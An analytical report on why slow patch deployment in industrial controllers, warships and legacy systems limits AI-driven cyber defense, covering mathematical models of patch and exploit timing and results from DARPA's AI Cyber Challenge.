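# Slow patching of military and legacy systems as a limit on AI cyber defense

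## From a discovered flaw to a protected system

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, for instance to steal data or stop a machine from working. A patch is a change to software already in use that removes a vulnerability. AI can now find vulnerabilities and write patches for them in minutes or hours, but a patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. In industrial plants, weapons and some government networks, installation can take months or years.

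That delay is relevant to military strategy. Suppose one country pulls ahead in AI and uses it to find ways into a rival's power grid and air defenses. A year later, the rival catches up and uses its own AI for defense. How quickly it could fix the vulnerabilities depends partly on how good its AI is and partly on how long its engineers need to install a finished patch on machines in use.

### One vulnerability, stage by stage

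In an invented example, a small library of code decodes messages that arrive over a network. Its programmer forgot to check the length of each message, so an overlong one spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker can craft a message that makes the machine run the attacker's instructions. Many products contain the library. Such sharing is normal. The Chrome browser and its sister projects rely on more than 2,300 pieces of outside code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The products that contain the library in this example include a web browser, a controller that opens and closes valves at a chemical plant, and a radar console aboard a warship.

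Someone first has to find the flaw. That may be an employee of the vendor (the company that makes the product), an outside researcher, or someone working for a government that plans to keep it secret. AI can do much of the searching. Google's security team runs AI agents over Chrome's source code, gives them the record of past flaws, and uses another agent to critique their findings. The team repeats the search because the same model can find different flaws on different runs. This work can be done without taking a system out of service or getting official approval, but it requires a copy of the software, which is easy to get for a browser and hard to get for a warship's radar.

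Someone who finds the flaw and wants it fixed reports it to the vendor, whose staff confirm that it is real and decide how urgent it is. At Google, a person used to spend 5 to 30 minutes on each report, sometimes more. An automated system now discards duplicates, reruns the attack on the affected versions and sends the case to the right engineer. For the valve controller, staff may also need to test the physical device on a bench to confirm the flaw.

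Writing and releasing the fix, called patch development, is also the vendor's job. Here the fix is a line or two that checks the length, plus tests to show that nothing else broke. Google's agents propose several fixes, choose among them and write the tests, and a human developer reviews the result. This stage may never happen for a legacy system, an old system still in use whose maker, source code, parts or expertise may no longer be available. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, that no patch will come once a vendor has ended support. An owner with capable AI might write a patch anyway, but would then have to test it without the vendor's help.

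The vendor then releases the patch, usually with a public notice that describes the flaw. AI can help write these notices. Chrome went from a new version every four weeks to one every two weeks in September 2026 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*), and Google ships security updates between versions. Makers of safety-critical equipment move more slowly. They may tell customers not to install a patch until the maker has finished testing and certifying it, and customers who install it sooner can lose their warranty and future support.

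The work then passes to the deployer, the organization that runs the machines. In this last phase, called patch deployment, the deployer tests and approves the released patch and installs it on the machines that need it. CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors handle vulnerability reports. The table of duties in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists only the deployer for this phase. The people who understood the flaw well enough to find or fix it have finished their work by then.

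The plant's engineers will want to test the patch on a spare controller before they install it on one that operates live valves. Testing lowers the chance that the patch halts production, but it also leaves the flaw open longer. Souppaya and Scarfone write that people inside organizations have argued over patching for decades, mainly because of this trade-off. AI can write test cases and read the results, but it cannot supply the spare controller or shorten a test that has to run through a full production cycle.

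Someone then has to approve the patch. In a company, that may be a plant manager. A US government system needs an authorization to operate, the formal decision that its security risk is acceptable for use. Weapon systems need one too, and *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the role of the officials who grant it. Other rules can delay a patch that works. For example, an agency that must use government-validated encryption may have to wait if the encryption module in the update has not yet passed validation. AI can draft the paperwork and assemble the evidence, which may save weeks, but a person still has to accept the risk.

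After months of waiting, installing the patch may take only a few minutes. The file has to reach the machine, either over a network or on a disc that someone carries to the site. Often the program or the whole machine must restart before the new code takes effect. So someone has to be able to reach the machine at a time when it can be shut down.

Last, the deployer verifies that the patch is in place and working. Automated tools do this well on networked machines, and they have to keep checking, because restoring a machine from an old backup brings the vulnerability back. Sometimes a patch changes other settings and creates a new vulnerability, or breaks something the plant needs, and the staff have to remove it.

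### Zero-days, known vulnerabilities and the exposure window

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no patch, because the maker either does not know about it or has not yet fixed it. A known vulnerability has been published and usually has a patch, but attackers can still use it on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Security researchers call such attacks N-day attacks, where N is the number of days since the flaw became public.

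Patch latency is the time from the discovery of a vulnerability to its removal from a given machine. The exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and the machine is unpatched. Suppose the vendor learns of the message flaw on March 1 and releases a patch on March 3, an attacker has an exploit by March 4, and the plant installs the patch at its scheduled shutdown on September 3. Patch latency is 186 days and the exposure window is 183. If AI helps the vendor release the patch on March 2, the plant still installs it on September 3. If the attacker built the exploit from the patch, the exploit also arrives a day earlier, and the exposure window grows to 184 days. If a foreign government had privately found the flaw and built an exploit the year before, the window opened then, without the plant or the vendor knowing.

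An attacker can work from a patch by comparing the old version of the program with the new one to see what changed. In this case the change is a new check on message length, and anyone who sees it knows to try an overlong message. The technique, called patch diffing, also works on compiled programs whose source code is secret, though it takes more effort. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that this used to be slow work for specialists, which gave defenders time to install patches. AI takes away much of that time. Google also warns its business customers, in its *Chrome Security Update FAQ*, that attacks on a fixed flaw become easier and cheaper once the fix is out. Because Chrome's source code is public, the fix is visible there before users receive it.

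This hardly matters for a machine that updates overnight, but if a machine updates every other year, a published patch can increase the danger for most of the time until it is installed. A military can reduce this danger by keeping the patches for its own weapons software secret. It cannot do the same for the commercial components inside those weapons, whose makers, as GAO observed, usually announce their security patches publicly.

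### A browser, a plant controller and a warship

Chrome has downloaded its updates in the background since 2008. Google says it takes one to two days to confirm a flaw, fix it, test the fix and release it. The update then doesn't take effect until the user restarts the browser, which people put off because they are in the middle of something. Google considers this wait a significant source of risk and is trying to eliminate it. On Apple computers, Chrome now restarts itself if an update is pending and no window is open, and engineers are working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Chrome is about the easiest case, since Google controls the whole process and restarting takes the user little effort, but the wait for a restart can still take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

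The valve controller belongs to an industrial control system, the computers that run a physical process such as power, water or manufacturing. Restarting it may mean stopping the process. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains that owners have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, that both the vendor and the plant need to test an update thoroughly, and that the plant may have to revalidate the system as part of the change. The equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and much of it runs operating systems that their vendors no longer patch. Some of it is at remote sites that are hard to reach. Some plants run duplicate components in parallel, which in principle lets engineers patch one while the other keeps running.

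A plant that cannot patch yet can still use a compensating control, a protection that reduces risk while the vulnerability remains. For example, it can cut the controller off from the office network, which makes it harder for an attacker to send the overlong message that exploits the flaw.

The radar console has most of the plant's problems, and it also moves. James Day and Justin Fanelli, two technology leaders in the Navy Department, write in Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software* (2026) that updates to combat systems on US Navy ships used to wait for a maintenance period and a formal test event, on a schedule that ran to years. They say the Navy now sends updates over the air to radar, sonar and weapons systems on ships at sea. Day and Fanelli are writing about their own programs, and they do not say how many ships get such updates or how long one takes. *War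 on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reports a similar claim from an admiral in charge of combat systems, who said in April 2026 that software improvements were reaching deployed ships faster than ever before.

Sending the file by radio gets it to the ship, but the update must still be certified, which takes longer. The Navy's new integrated combat system will be updated and certified on a six-month cycle, according to Defence Connect's *Lockheed Martin delivers first integrated combat system to US Navy*. Downloads to ships have also been unreliable. Gamboa (2020), in *NAVWAR Delivers SAILOR Download Manager; Increases Fleet Readiness Worldwide*, reported that even after an improvement, about half of all attempts to download files larger than 4 megabytes from a Navy support site failed. Weapons stationed in hostile regions can be even harder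 to update. Crews must wait to update some of them until the weapons return to a safe location, according to Packet Storm's *GAO Report Slams DoD Cyber Security Practices*.

### The argument in four steps

The worry about a state that falls behind in AI combines these delays with a gap in capability. Call the state ahead in AI the leading state and its rival the trailing state. The argument then runs:

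1. The leading state's AI finds vulnerabilities in the trailing state's critical systems and builds working exploits for them.
2. The trailing state later gains AI that can find the same vulnerabilities and write patches.
3. The patches reach the critical systems slowly, because testing, approval and installation depend on planned outages, signatures and physical access.
4. So those systems stay open to attack for a period that better bug finding cannot shorten.

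Evidence that AI can break browsers would only partly support the opening claim. To confirm it, AI would have to find and exploit flaws in plant controllers and weapons software, preferably without the source code, which an attacker will seldom have. The attacker also needs a way in. Disconnecting a system from the internet protects it less than one might expect because, as GAO noted, malicious code can travel on USB devices and discs. If exploits built in a laboratory regularly failed on the real equipment, or if attackers could not obtain the software, the argument would fail at this step.

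The claim that the trailing state catches up depends on how soon it gets comparable AI and whether that AI finds the same flaws as the attacker's. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that by most assessments China either already had AI with cyber abilities like those of the leading US models or was less than a year from having it. If two AI systems search the same code and mostly report the same flaws, a defender who catches up can expect to find what the attacker found. If the two sets barely overlap, the claim is false, and the trailing state would be patching one set of flaws while the attacker held another. The trailing state has the advantage of being able to inspect its own machines, but where it bought them abroad, it may lack the source code and depend on a foreign vendor for the patch.

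Records can test slow installation more directly than the rest of the argument. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that deploying patches is often much slower than developing them, so there is little to gain from writing them faster. Confirming this for critical systems requires knowing when each patch was released and when each machine received it. Peacetime dates show what organizations do when a shutdown seems worse than the risk of an attack, but a government that expected an attack next month might order the shutdown. Emergencies are therefore better evidence. If owners who treat a patch as urgent install it on plant controllers and ships within days, most of the ordinary delay comes from priorities. If they still need months, the delay comes from the testing and the hardware. Most of the accounts above are also American, and in many versions of the argument the United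 States is the leading state. A trailing state might patch faster or slower.

The conclusion also assumes that only a patch can protect the system. Souppaya and Scarfone note that patching or upgrading is the only response that eliminates a vulnerability without removing functions from the machine. But a state in danger may be willing to lose some functions, or to settle for a compensating control that makes the exploit useless in practice. Trials in which skilled attackers target unpatched machines behind such protections would show how well those protections work. AI might also shorten deployment itself by automating tests or preparing approvals, in which case the claim about bug finding would still be true but would matter less. A separate strategic dispute is whether the remaining exposure would be enough for a disarming first strike, an attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate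 effectively.

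## Mathematical models of the race between patches and exploits

The share of patch latency that AI can remove depends on which stages take the most time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw in a valve controller takes 30 days to find, that the vendor takes 14 days to write the patch, and that the plant takes 730 days to test, approve and install it. Patch latency is then 774 days. If AI cuts the finding and writing to one day in total, latency falls by 43 days to 731, a saving of less than 6 percent. If the same flaw were in a browser whose users install updates within 7 days, saving those 43 days would cut latency from 51 days to 8, or by 84 percent.

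Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Even if AI found the flaw and wrote the patch instantly, the controller's repair would be only 1.06 times as fast. Halving the 774 days would require cutting deployment to 386 days, with AI doing everything else in one day.

This arithmetic treats every delay as fixed and leaves out the attacker. Forty-three days matter a great deal if the attack comes on day 740. Among the owners of a country's thousands of controllers, some patch in the first month and others never do, so the useful number is the share of machines open to attack on a given day. Calculating that share requires the distribution of each delay and a curve for when exploits appear.

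### Three curves fitted to real delays

CSET's finding that there is little to gain from writing patches faster comes from a mathematical model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022). The model starts on the day a flaw becomes public and uses separate fitted curves for the delays in writing a patch, deploying it, and writing an exploit.

In the data they used, vendors already had a patch on that day for 78 percent of flaws. For the other 22 percent, the wait follows a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. The share of these flaws with a patch by day t is:

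W(t) = 1 − exp(−(t / 18.2)^0.57)

The scale parameter is 18.2 days, the time by which vendors have finished about 63 percent of patches. The exponent, 0.57, describes how a vendor's chance of finishing a patch changes as the flaw ages. If the exponent were 1, the chance of finishing it the next day would be the same whether the flaw had waited a week or a year. Because it is below 1, the chance falls over time. Half the patches therefore arrive within about 10 days, but a few take so long that the average wait is about 29 days.

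Deployment follows a simpler exponential curve:

D(t) = 1 − exp(−t / 144)

Each day, owners patch about one in 144 of the machines that are still unpatched. Half the machines have the patch after 100 days, three quarters after 200, and seven eighths after 300. The 100-day figure comes from a field study of ordinary computers. That study did not separate the time taken to write patches from the time taken to deploy them, so deployment alone may be somewhat faster.

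For exploits, Lohn and Jackson used dates from ExploitDB, a public archive. The share of flaws with an exploit by day t is a power law with a brake on it:

X(t) = 0.135 × t^0.349 × exp(−0.00079t)

The formula gives the share of flaws with an exploit as 13 percent after one day, half by day 50 and 62 percent by day 100. It includes a term that slows the curve's growth because some flaws never get an exploit. That term also makes the curve peak at about 80 percent on day 442 and then decline, which is impossible for a running total, so the formula is best not used after the first year or so. Lohn and Jackson compared it with 160 exploits from a private developer and found close agreement. But they did not know how many flaws that developer had passed over, and they picked the number, about 80, that made the two curves match. The comparison therefore supports the shape of the curve but provides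 little evidence for its height.

A vendor has to write a patch before anyone can deploy it, so those two delays add up. The share of machines patched by day t is:

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ w(s) × D(t − s) ds

Here w is the density of W, the rate at which patches appear on day s. A patch that appears on day s has had t − s days to spread, and the integral adds up all the possible days. The equation printed in the paper instead multiplies the two cumulative curves, W and D, which must be wrong because once both are close to 1, the integral grows by about 1 every day and soon passes 100 percent. The error seems confined to the printed equation, since the correct form reproduces the published results.

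A machine is exposed if it is unpatched and an exploit exists, so the exposed share on day t is (1 − F(t)) × X(t), where F(t) is the share of machines patched and X(t) is the share of flaws with an exploit. The exposed share peaks at 41 percent on day 55, when 78 percent of machines are still unpatched and 52 percent of flaws have an exploit. After a year it falls to 8.5 percent.

These results apply to the 22 percent of flaws that became public before a patch existed. For the rest, the writing delay is zero, and the same equations give a peak of about 36 percent on day 45. Having a patch ready when a flaw becomes public helps surprisingly little when machines take this long to receive it.

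### Speeding up one stage at a time

The table shows which stage matters most by comparing the exposed share on day 100 under different inputs, again for flaws that became public before a patch existed. "Instant" means that every flaw has an exploit from the first day.

| Change to the model | Exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Instant patches | 31% |
| Instant exploits | 60% |
| Instant patches and exploits | 50% |
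| Deployment five times faster | 10% |
| Instant patches and exploits, deployment five times faster | 3% |

Exposure falls by 6 percentage points if AI writes patches instantly and rises by 23 if it writes exploits instantly. If AI does both, exposure depends only on how long deployment takes. With an average deployment wait of 144 days, half the machines are still exposed at day 100 (exp(−100/144) ≈ 0.50). Making deployment five times faster cuts the average wait to 28.8 days and the exposed share to 3% (exp(−100/28.8) ≈ 0.03).

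The modeled damage from instant exploits comes partly from assuming that AI can exploit every flaw. If AI could exploit only 80 percent of flaws, roughly the ceiling in the ExploitDB data, and both patches and exploits were written instantly, 40 percent of machines would be exposed, slightly more than the 37 percent at the start. The claim that equal progress in writing patches and exploits favors attackers therefore depends heavily on what share of flaws AI can exploit, but the case for deploying patches faster does not.

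Lohn and Jackson chose a fivefold improvement as an example of partial progress, but they do not show that anyone can achieve it. They note that it could come from better ways to test patches as well as from tools that install code, since both would speed up deployment.

The trailing state's problem looks most like the rows with instant exploits, because its rival has had the exploits for months. Day zero is effectively the day the trailing state's own AI finds the flaw. If that AI also writes the patch that day, exposure depends on how fast the patch is deployed. With the valve controller's 730-day average in place of 144 days, the exponential curve leaves 87 percent of machines exposed after 100 days and 61 percent after a year. A fivefold improvement would bring the average to 146 days, almost exactly the 144 Lohn and Jackson started from, and would leave half the machines exposed on day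 100.

### When repairs have to wait in line

Those curves follow one flaw at a time. But an AI search may report hundreds in a week, and the same few engineers have to deal with all of them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this as a queue. Findings that need action arrive at some rate, a team repairs them at a limited rate, and the rest pile up. The queue stays stable only if

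θ × k × r × U < μ

where U is the number of undiscovered flaws, r the fraction of them that ordinary testing finds in each period, k the factor by which AI speeds up the search, θ the share of findings that need action, and μ the number of repairs the team can finish. (Faghani splits r into several factors, such as how much of the system outsiders can reach.)

A hypothetical control network has 200 undiscovered flaws. Ordinary testing finds 1 percent of them a week, half of the findings need a repair, and the team can manage four repairs a week. Testing therefore creates one repair job a week, and no backlog forms unless AI makes the search more than four times as fast. At ten times the original speed, ten jobs arrive in the first week and the backlog initially grows by six a week.

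The backlog eventually stops growing, because each week of searching leaves fewer flaws to find. If nobody adds new ones, arrivals fall to four a week after about nine weeks, the backlog peaks at about 23, and the team clears it by about week 22. In software that changes constantly, the long-run workload depends on how quickly new flaws are added, and AI only finds them sooner. Legacy systems have an unexpected advantage, because code that hardly changes gains few new flaws and a determined owner might work through the old ones.

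The supply of undiscovered flaws may not run out. In the same paper as their patching model, Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of discovery as a power law, falling with time as C × t^(−α). For simple automated testing, α is between 2 and 4, and discoveries nearly stop within months. For groups of human researchers, α is about 0.4, and when α is below 1 the total number of flaws found grows without limit. Their figures for human researchers imply roughly 100 flaws found in a single product in the first year and 400 after ten years. If AI searches more like the humans, the trailing state might never exhaust the supply, and an attacker might keep finding flaws that the defender has missed.

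Faghani's model also treats a flaw as harmless until the owner finds it and adds it to the backlog, so finding a flaw makes the network look less safe until someone repairs it. This is reasonable for a company whose attackers learn of flaws from public notices, but it makes the model a poor guide to this conflict because it gets the risk backwards for a state whose rival found the flaws first. Such a state was already exposed, and it can at least use a long list of known flaws to decide which machines to isolate.

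### How an intrusion spreads

The second half of Faghani's model links machines into a network. A compromised machine can infect its neighbors, more easily if the connection is strong and the neighbor has many open flaws. Segmentation, which divides a network so that intruders cannot move freely through it, weakens the connections. Faghani multiplies these effects together for every pair of machines and puts the results in a matrix M. An intrusion dies out, for a fixed backlog, if

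κ × ρ(M) < δ

where κ scales how fast compromise spreads, δ is the rate at which defenders clean or isolate machines, and ρ(M) is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. It acts much like the reproduction number of a disease. In a network where every machine has identical links, ρ(M) is just the combined strength of one machine's links, after the adjustment for open flaws.

Suppose each machine has ten links of strength 0.2 and one open flaw. In Faghani's standard setting, a machine with B open flaws has a susceptibility of 1 − exp(−0.55B), which is 0.42 for one flaw. ρ(M) is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.85. With κ at 1 and δ at 0.5, the intrusion spreads if ρ(M) is above 0.5, so it spreads here. Cutting link strength by 60 percent lowers ρ(M) to 0.34, and the intrusion dies out. Halving the average number of open flaws also stops it, but only just, because ρ(M) falls to 0.48.

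When each machine has four open flaws, susceptibility is 0.89, and repairing half the flaws lowers it only to 0.67. The intrusion still spreads, and would do so even if the owner also weakened the links by 60 percent. An attacker needs only one open flaw, so a half-finished repair campaign can achieve very little.

Faghani then simulated 260 machines over 70 time steps. The main comparison used a network dominated by a few highly connected hubs, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast. The final risk score, which weights each compromised machine by its importance, was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with links weakened by 60 percent, and 0.623 with both.

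In the paper's results table, faster repair reduces the spread of compromise in networks of this kind far more than segmentation does, but the abstract claims that segmentation can reduce it more. Faghani reran this comparison after changing the model, so the abstract's claim may be left over from an earlier version.

The table doesn't show which measure a real owner should choose. Doubling repair capacity and cutting link strength by 60 percent are arbitrary amounts with unknown costs, and a plant that can patch only during a shutdown may be unable to double its repair capacity. Faghani describes the simulation as synthetic and its results as qualitative. The simulated attack is also extremely fast, with a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, falling within about 2.4 time steps even with doubled repair capacity. Only trials on real equipment can show how well segmentation holds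 up against skilled attackers.

### When both sides get faster

Two other queue models suggest, for different reasons, that the balance between attack and defense would shift even if AI made both faster by the same factor.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, quadrupled the rates at which flaws appear, attackers write exploits and defenders patch flaws. The number of open flaws at any moment stayed the same, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. These levels don't quite add up. At the original rates, five new flaws and at most 2.5 patches per unit of time must leave at least 2.5 exploits. The fourfold increase is sound, since it follows from running every process four times as fast. It is less alarming than it looks, because there are four times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same share of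 them before a patch.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) offers a counterexample to the idea that deployment is always the limit. In its model, attackers who use a flaw attract other attackers, so their number can grow exponentially until the patch arrives. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth is slower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity (the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive).

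In one example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. The expected number of exploits is 34 per flaw. Doubling AI capability on both sides raises attacker growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and spare patching capacity to 1.20. Spare capacity rises the most because total patching capacity grows while the number of flaws to patch does not. Discovery is now the slowest part of the defense, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite because attacker growth exceeds the discovery rate. Most flaws still attract few exploits, but rare ones that stay hidden for a long time attract so many that no finite average exists.

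This result depends on AI doubling the whole patching rate, including installation. If AI doubles discovery but machines still receive patches at the old pace, spare capacity stays at 0.20 and patching remains the bottleneck. The assumption that attackers draw in more attackers also fits criminals better than governments, since a state preparing a strike would keep its exploit to itself and might use it only once. Still, the example shows a risk for a trailing state that invests only in faster deployment, because it cannot deploy a patch for a flaw that no defender has found.

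### Where legacy systems break the assumptions

The exploit curve, which has half of all flaws exploited by day 50, is the most dated part of Lohn and Jackson's model. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the Mythos model started from a published patch and produced its first demonstration exploit for a flaw in the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It went on to build eight exploits, the slowest in under six hours. Shehada and Qian (2026) found in *Aftershock* that AI agents wrote exploits for Android phones in hours, while fixes took months to arrive.

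Real attacks have also sped up. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the average time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically begin before the patch is out. The figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate covers only flaws that attackers exploited, but it makes the table's rows with instant exploits the more realistic ones for common software. There is less evidence for plant controllers and weapons. An attacker without the source code or the hardware may still need weeks, in which case the old curve could be more accurate.

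A second problem is that a single average deployment rate can hide very slow machines. Windows patches typically reach 90 percent of an organization's enrolled devices within seven days, according to SecurityWeek's report on Anthropic's account of the Mythos test, though a forced restart may come only on day 11. On an exponential curve, 90 percent in seven days means an average of about three days. In a hypothetical network where nine in ten machines follow that curve and the rest take 730 days on average, the overall average is 76 days. A single exponential curve with that average would leave 0.8 percent of machines unpatched after a year. The actual share would be 6 percent, all of them slow machines, which could be the ones that run the power grid.

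Measured repair times have this kind of long tail. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that an exponential curve fitted the time from report to fix badly, because it underestimated how often very long delays occur. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, found the same in that data. They also studied a logistics company's security tickets, which departed from the exponential in a different way, with a cluster of repair times around seven days that probably reflects the company's own targets. The open-source data records when the code was fixed, but not when users installed the fix. The company's tickets record roughly when staff put a fix in place, but only for one firm's ordinary IT. Both data sets show that the exponential fits badly even where repairs are comparatively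 easy, but neither can be used to estimate how long the tail is for a warship or a power station.

Lohn and Jackson also assume that the stages are independent, though they acknowledge that this may be wrong. In old systems the same causes tend to slow several stages. If the last engineer who understood a controller has retired, writing and testing a patch both take longer. Suppose writing and testing each take 10 days for half of all systems and 300 days for the other half. Then half of the systems wait 600 days. A model that treated the stages as independent would combine fast writing with slow testing, or the reverse, in half of the systems. It would give the same average wait but predict a 600-day wait for only a quarter of the systems.

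Some machines never get a patch, and deploying patches five times faster does not help them. The exponential curve leaves them out, because it falls toward zero as if every machine were eventually patched. If 20 percent of a state's critical machines have no vendor or cannot run the new code, the exposed share in the best row of the table rises from 3 percent to more than 22 percent.

The exponential curve can also overstate how many machines stay unpatched for a long time. It gives an unpatched machine the same chance of being patched every day, but many plants patch on a schedule. If a plant installs every waiting patch during one annual shutdown, no patch waits more than 365 days, and the average wait is about half a year. An exponential curve with the same average would leave 14 percent of machines unpatched after a year. Queue models also fit such plants poorly, because engineers can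 install many tested patches during one shutdown, so the wait depends more on the shutdown date than on the number of flaws. Faster testing helps only when it gets a patch ready for a shutdown it would otherwise have missed. Holding the shutdown earlier shortens the wait for every patch that is ready by then.

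## Competition tests of automatic bug finding and repair

The mathematical models assume that AI can write patches quickly and that the patches work. The largest controlled test of both assumptions is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organized it with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find vulnerabilities, prove they exist and repair them without human help.

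In the 2016 final of DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines attacked and repaired compiled programs on an operating system made for the event. The winner, Mayhem, scored zero in several later rounds because of system failures, according to techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*. The newer contest used real open-source projects, gave the systems the source code, and let them use large language models.

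### The rules of the final

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in 2024, and the top seven each won $2 million and a place in the final. There, each system ran for about 143 hours without human control. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It draws on the systems' source code, the competition database, and conversations with the organizers and all seven teams. Many of the researchers belonged to the winning team, and others were rival finalists or contest organizers. This gave them unusually good access, but also a stake in how the contest looks.

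The scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The organizers planted 63 flaws in them, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that the answers would not be in any language model's training data. In 16 tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project. In the other 32, it received a recent change to the code and had six hours to check whether the change had introduced a flaw.

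| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a bug report from another tool is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the proof, patch and report for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A submission earned full points if made immediately and half if made at the deadline. The organizers also reduced a team's score on each task if many of its submissions were wrong. Zhang and colleagues' examples fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of correct submissions. A team lost almost nothing if 90 percent of its submissions were correct, and 13 percent of its score if only 40 percent were.

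A patch had to remove the flaw and keep the program working. In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if that same system had proved the flaw existed. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams, which made it harder to score with a patch that blocked only one way of triggering the flaw.

### From a crash to a tested patch

If one of these systems received the message-decoding library with the missing length check, it would start by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. A small test program called a harness passes the inputs to one part of the project. Extra code called a sanitizer stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't and reports where this happened.

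Random changes rarely produce a message that the library will accept, so six of the seven teams had a language model read the source code and write a short Python script that generates well-formed messages. Five systems also had an AI agent read the code, look for likely flaws and try to write inputs that would cause a crash directly. The fuzzer then used both the successful and failed attempts as starting points.

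The proof in this example is an overlong message that reliably crashes the program. To open a valve, an attacker would need an exploit, a message that takes control of the machine. Contestants did not have to produce one.

The system then writes the patch. The sanitizer's report may point to a function that copies data when the missing check belongs elsewhere, so an agent searches the code for the cause. It adds the check, rebuilds the program, sends the overlong message again and runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the agent uses the error to try again.

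The teams organized patching differently. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, had eight patching agents and stopped when any of them produced a valid patch. Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, divided the job among four agents that diagnosed the flaw, planned the fix, wrote it and analyzed failures. The system from Shellphish, an academic team, fuzzed the patched program for another five minutes to check whether it still crashed. Three of the systems could also patch a suspected flaw without a proof, but they held such patches back because wrong ones lowered a team's score.

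### How many flaws the systems fixed

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, down from two hours.

Some early reports, such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, give 77 percent as the share of planted flaws found in the final and 61 percent as the share patched. Those figures use the organizers' first count of 70 planted flaws, which they later corrected to 63. DARPA's corrected announcement still mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that the systems identified. The systems patched 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent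 of those they found.

No single system did as well as all of them combined. Team Atlanta, which won, submitted 37 different patches, of which 31 (84 percent) were correct. It also submitted 43 different proofs, so it missed at least 11 planted flaws that other systems found. That gap is partly accidental, because the team's system, Atlantis, failed without warning on every task from one Java project, which contained seven of the planted flaws.

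DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle, according to slides by DARPA's program manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. They made only about 590 submissions that were not duplicates, so the average probably includes duplicates. Spending per patch was much higher. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or $3,300 for each correct patch, and dividing all seven teams' spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300. Any government could afford either price for its critical software.

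The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. They patched 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without a proof, and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches. The C result is weak evidence that the systems are worse at patching C, because six flaws is a very small sample and DARPA reports that the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. A real weakness in C would be worrying, since controllers and weapons often run software written in it.

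### Why the winner won

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Compiling the tasks based on Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer, took about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and the third-placed security company, Theori, both stopped scoring at about this stage, probably because their disks had filled up. In the last-placed system, the machine that assigned the work ran out of memory and never recovered. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its code for submitting patches.

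Accuracy also affected the rankings, and Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong submissions. Only 32 percent of its patches were correct, mainly because it submitted bursts of incorrect ones on a few tasks.

These failures make the 68 percent a poor measure of what AI could patch in 2025. For a better measure, Zhang and colleagues tested two simple agents on the same 63 flaws in a laboratory, giving them the inputs that caused the crashes. The agents were MultiRetrieval, a basic patching agent from Atlantis, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, running a model that predated the final. Each agent had three runs per flaw. MultiRetrieval correctly patched 31 flaws for $222 in model fees, and Claude Code correctly patched 33 for $120.

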